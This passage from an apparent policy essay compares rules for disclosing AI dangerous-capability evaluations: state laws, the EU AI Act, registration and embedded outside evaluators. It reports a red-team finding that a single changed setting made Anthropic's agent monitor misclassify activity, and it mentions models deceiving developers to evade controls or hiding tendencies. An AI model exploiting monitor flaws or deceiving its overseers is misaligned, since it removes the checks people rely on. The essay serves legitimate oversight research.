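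An interval helps only if the threshold is clear and fixed. The trial by Hong and colleagues can be reassuring or inconclusive depending on whether the threshold is a number of percentage points or a ratio, so a developer would have to choose one before seeing the data. Thresholds in words are even easier to reinterpret. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people trying to develop new weapons. It said it had not meant this kind of help and would probably revise the wording. By August, Anthropic's Risk Report included a section on an updated threshold for these weapons. The old wording may well have been poor, but outsiders can judge such a change only if they can see both versions and the results that came between them. Access to this record is especially important because, as Reed and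 colleagues found, developers tend not to state in their model reports which results would have changed their conclusion.

Graded wording would also do little to change which results developers publish. A company with P = 0.07 would have to report "weak evidence" that its model helps people do something dangerous, rather than just saying it found no significant uplift. That is more honest, but it gives the company a reason to avoid the scale. With P = 0.2, it could report "little or no evidence" of uplift, which many readers would find more reassuring than "not significant". Requiring the whole interval to lie below the danger threshold would remove the advantage of a small study, because a trial with 25 people per group would usually fail that test even if the model were harmless.

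## What could bring unpublished AI evaluations into the open?

A rule about intervals and danger thresholds improves only the results that a developer publishes. To uncover unpublished results, someone outside the company has to know that an evaluation took place and be able to obtain the result. Laws in three US states and the European Union now partly meet these needs. Under the state laws, the largest developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but they report on models they keep in-house only to officials, in confidence. Voluntary measures could go further. The most ambitious is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee.

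| Measure | Does it reveal that an evaluation exists? | Does it compel the result? | Who can block or redact it? | Does it cover internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Partly, at release | A summary | The developer, for listed reasons | Only in confidential summaries |
| Illinois law | Partly, and an auditor can check | A summary, plus an audit report | The developer, for the same reasons | In confidential summaries and, to some extent, the audit |
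| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | To the regulator | A full report to the regulator, sometimes a public summary | The developer, in the public version | Disputed |
| Subpoena | Only to the agency | Yes, to the agency | A court can narrow it | Yes |
| Registration in advance | Yes | No | Nobody, once the entry is public | If the rules include them |
| Reporting standards | No | No | The developer | Only if a report does |
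| Embedded assessments | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it | The developer, within agreed limits | Yes |

### What three state laws make public

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts three states with laws on the most powerful AI models. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, but its requirements for a safety framework and a yearly outside audit start in 2028.

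The main disclosure rules are nearly the same in AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They apply in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under that framework, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

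Developers write their own frameworks, so they largely decide which assessments the rule covers. Suppose a framework requires three biology tests, and the developer's researchers run a fourth on their own initiative and get alarming results. On a plain reading, the developer must summarise the three tests and can leave out the fourth. None of the three laws requires a list of every test.

A company that did this and then announced that the risk was low might break a different rule. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition may be the better protection against selective publication, but it works only if somebody finds out about the fourth test. California and Illinois protect certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. New York's legislators removed similar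 protections from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million in each state, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company these rules fully cover.

Developers can redact what they publish only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and no official has to approve it before publication.

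These duties may not last. A draft bill in Congress from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What only officials see

| Law | What the public gets | What only an authority gets |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days |
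| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a summary of each yearly audit and a redacted copy of the audit report | The same as New York |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and model report; serious incident reports |

Under the state laws, developers must publish results only once they make a model available to others. If a company trains a model, gets alarming results and shelves the model, it doesn't have to publish a report, though it may have to send one to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

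According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries sent to the state confidential.

Confidential reports still have some use. An official who reads a worrying summary in March can compare it with the system card in June and ask what changed. New York's office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies. But the official sees only the developer's summary of the assessments it chose to make. A test on a shelved model that nobody uses may not count as an assessment of internal use.

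The duty to report incidents does not fill this gap. Most of the listed incidents involve actual death, injury or other harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk, but this does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke it. A developer that finds in an evaluation that its model could help someone make a nerve agent would not have to report this as an incident.

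### The Illinois audit

An early draft of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. New York's bill originally had an audit requirement too, but MultiState reports that neither final law included one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois goes significantly further than the other two states on audits.

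From 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can, however, require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

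By checking a random sample, an auditor with this access could catch assessments that the company ran under its framework but left out of its model report. Suppose the company ran 60 assessments and omitted six. If the auditor picked ten at random from the internal logs and looked for them in the published summaries, the chance of finding at least one omission would be 68%, rising to 92% with a sample of 20. This works only if the logs are complete, just as the count of unpublished survey experiments depended on a full list of studies begun.

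The audit tests compliance with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. It does not repeat the evaluations or decide whether the model is safe. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks they scored, and a framework full of such phrases would be easy to comply with. The state receives only the redacted report, and the developer may apply the same redactions when officials ask for access. So the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, could be the only outsider who reads the evidence in full.

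### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

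A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a full report on each covered model, including evaluation results, when it brings the model to market. The company has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore receives more information than a US state does, although the European public could see less than Californians do.

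The Code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. These evaluators must have "appropriate" access to the model, information and time, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and retrain it. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

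Evaluators can only disclose what their access to a model lets them find. An evaluator who can only question a model for a few days may miss an ability that some retraining would have brought out, and the AI Office would then receive an honestly reported null result about a dangerous model.

It is unclear how far the EU's rules apply to models that a company never sells. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers developers' internal tests.

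### Subpoenas after something has gone wrong

An investigator can also demand documents that no disclosure rule covers. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

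A subpoena can cover test results on internal models, and the company can't redact a finding just to keep it private. However, investigators need a reason to investigate and some idea of what to ask for, so this kind of disclosure usually comes after an incident. Federal law also keeps most of what the FTC obtains this way confidential. The public may see this material only if the agency brings a case, and then only the parts that are relevant to whether the company misled its customers.

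### Registering evaluations before the results are known

A public register would let outsiders see that an evaluation existed without waiting for an incident. Before starting a test, a developer would record the date, the model, the ability being tested, the main outcome it will measure and the result that would change its mind. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements listing their owners, offices and contacts. These filings could also list evaluations.

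When a plan is too dangerous to publish in full, the developer could lodge it with a trusted body and publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the file. In practice nobody can reconstruct a detailed plan from its hash, but changing one word would produce a different code. An auditor could therefore confirm later that the developer had not rewritten the plan after seeing the result.

Registration suits uplift studies best because they take weeks, involve outside participants and are few enough to list. Hong and colleagues have shown that a team can register one. Automated benchmarks are harder to register. A developer may run the same test on dozens of training snapshots, and an entry for each would make the important ones hard to find. It could also run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, then register the test after seeing the score as though it had not yet been run. A register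 could instead list each set of tests that will inform a decision to release a model or use it widely inside the company, along with the number of runs.

Registration alone would not compel anyone to publish. In economics, results from trials registered without an analysis plan were no less skewed toward statistical significance than those from unregistered trials. But registration would make it visible when an evaluation went unpublished, so a journalist, regulator or customer could follow up.

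Reporting standards such as STREAM can make a published result much easier to interpret, but they do not reveal unpublished ones. A standard could cover omissions by adding an item for how many relevant tests the developer ran on the model and why it left any out. A company could still give a false number, but that might count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under the state laws, whereas saying nothing might not.

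### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for embedded assessments. The evaluators would have roughly the same access to systems, staff and internal records as the company's own risk assessors. They could read unredacted model reports and the company's test results from different stages of training. If a worrying tendency grew and then suddenly vanished, they could ask whether the company had fixed the problem or only taught the model to hide it.

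Embedded evaluators can also find problems that nobody at the company knew about. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be checked. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also identified a problem that had left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

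Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since publicly committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has publicly promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The companies can still negotiate what the evaluators may publish.

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure. At the lowest level, the public never learns that a review happened. At the second, the evaluators name the company and give the review's purpose and dates, but no findings. A summary report adds the main findings, recommendations and limits on the evaluators' access. A detailed report also gives the methods and evidence, so that readers can judge whether the conclusions follow. When evaluators disclose a review without its findings, people may take the review itself as a sign that the company passed.

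They recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with the evaluators in control of the text. For redactions, they point to limits that Amodei has proposed. The company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point, because almost any bad safety result could cost a company sales. The state laws use the narrower term "trade secrets". A contract could use that term instead, or let someone other than the developer decide disputed cases.

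An exit clause would give the developer much more power than a right to redact would. Charnock and colleagues describe one that would let the developer block publication of all the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would replace a detailed report with a bare statement just when the findings were bad.

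The distortion would be larger if developers also invited evaluators mainly when they expected good news, a risk that Charnock and colleagues see in one-off reviews. Suppose there are 100 occasions for a review, and half would produce favourable findings. A developer that predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, and invites evaluators only when it expects a good result, will get 50 reviews, of which 40 are favourable. If it then uses an exit clause to block half of the ten bad reports, 89% of the reports readers see (40 of 45) will be favourable, compared with a true rate of 50%.

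If the company must disclose every review, readers can at least see that five reports are missing, which they could not do under the silent exit that METR accepted for its Frontier Risk Report. Continuous assessment removes most of the problem, because the developer no longer chooses when to be examined. Charnock and colleagues prefer it for other reasons, mainly that internal systems change quickly and that evaluators who stay can check whether fixes work. Other industries already work this way. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

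Few organisations have the staff for continuous access, and evaluators who share an office with a company's employees for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators where possible, or having their colleagues who are not based at the company review the findings.

### The case for keeping results private

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed biology evaluation might teach someone how to overcome a difficult step in making a weapon, and a report on a monitoring flaw could help an attacker exploit it before the developer fixes it. These risks justify withholding the dangerous details, but seldom justify concealing that a test took place or roughly how it turned out. The developer can give the full report to a government institute or vetted evaluator and publish a version without those details, as McCaslin and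 colleagues recommend.

Trade secrets are a more general worry. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and design. People who evaluate several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by supervising evaluators, having them work on company laptops and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

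Written findings can also be used in lawsuits. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer might reasonably fear the same for an evaluator's notes. A contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer of any such demand and seek a protective order, but it can't remove the risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear that risk, because a review that could never uncover anything damaging would provide no assurance.

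The hardest objection to answer is that strict publication terms could discourage companies from volunteering for assessment. When assessments are optional, companies that take part accept legal and reputational risks that the others avoid. The public could end up with fewer reviews, and perhaps none of the companies it most needs to know about. This is the best argument for exit clauses and generous redaction rights, but it is much weaker against a legal duty that applies to every large developer.

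A legal duty to publish every result could give companies a reason to run fewer tests or make fewer promises in their frameworks. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring a minimum set of tests, but the state laws require developers to describe how they will assess dangerous abilities and let them choose the tests.

When a developer withholds part of a report, the evaluators can still say whether the missing passages would change the conclusions. If they would not, readers can give the report more weight than if they saw only the redactions. If the evaluators call a redaction material, readers know to be cautious. METR has made statements of this kind. Such statements reveal nothing hazardous or proprietary, so the usual reasons for secrecy do not apply to them. Readers still have to trust the evaluators' judgement, so it helps to know who chose and paid them.

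### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

Drug companies and AI developers both test products they hope to sell, and both know more about the results than their customers do. Outsiders can notice that a result is missing only if the test was recorded in advance. The antidepressant trials showed that a commercial reason to hide results can be stronger than the ordinary habits of scientific publishing. Sponsors went unfined for a long time under the US trials law, and the states could see similar delays because their disclosure rules depend on their attorneys general bringing cases.

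A company can't sell a new drug in the US until the FDA approves it, so it has to run the trials and hand over the results. No US agency has that power over AI. A developer can release a model without approval, so it can run fewer tests and still sell its product, and no authority receives all the results. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it relies on the report that the developer writes.

AI models are also replaced much faster than drugs. US sponsors have a year after the main data are complete to post a trial's results, and the drug doesn't change in that time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and announced its successor two months later. An evaluation result posted after a year's delay would describe a model that few people still used. Quarterly reporting fits better, but it might still miss a model that a company trained, used internally and replaced between two reports.

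It is also harder to say what counts as one evaluation. A clinical trial has a fixed list of patients and a planned end, whereas a developer can change the instructions, give the model more attempts and rerun the test the same day. A law that required "all results" would need to define a result, or companies could comply by publishing thousands of scores that nobody could interpret.

Researchers could measure selective publication in antidepressant trials because the FDA's reviews of approved drugs were public. They won't be able to make a similar comparison using the confidential summaries that AI developers send to the states, even years later, unless the law changes or officials release them. Developers must keep unredacted originals for five years, which could help a future investigator, but this duty applies to passages they removed from a published document, not to results they never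 wrote up for publication.
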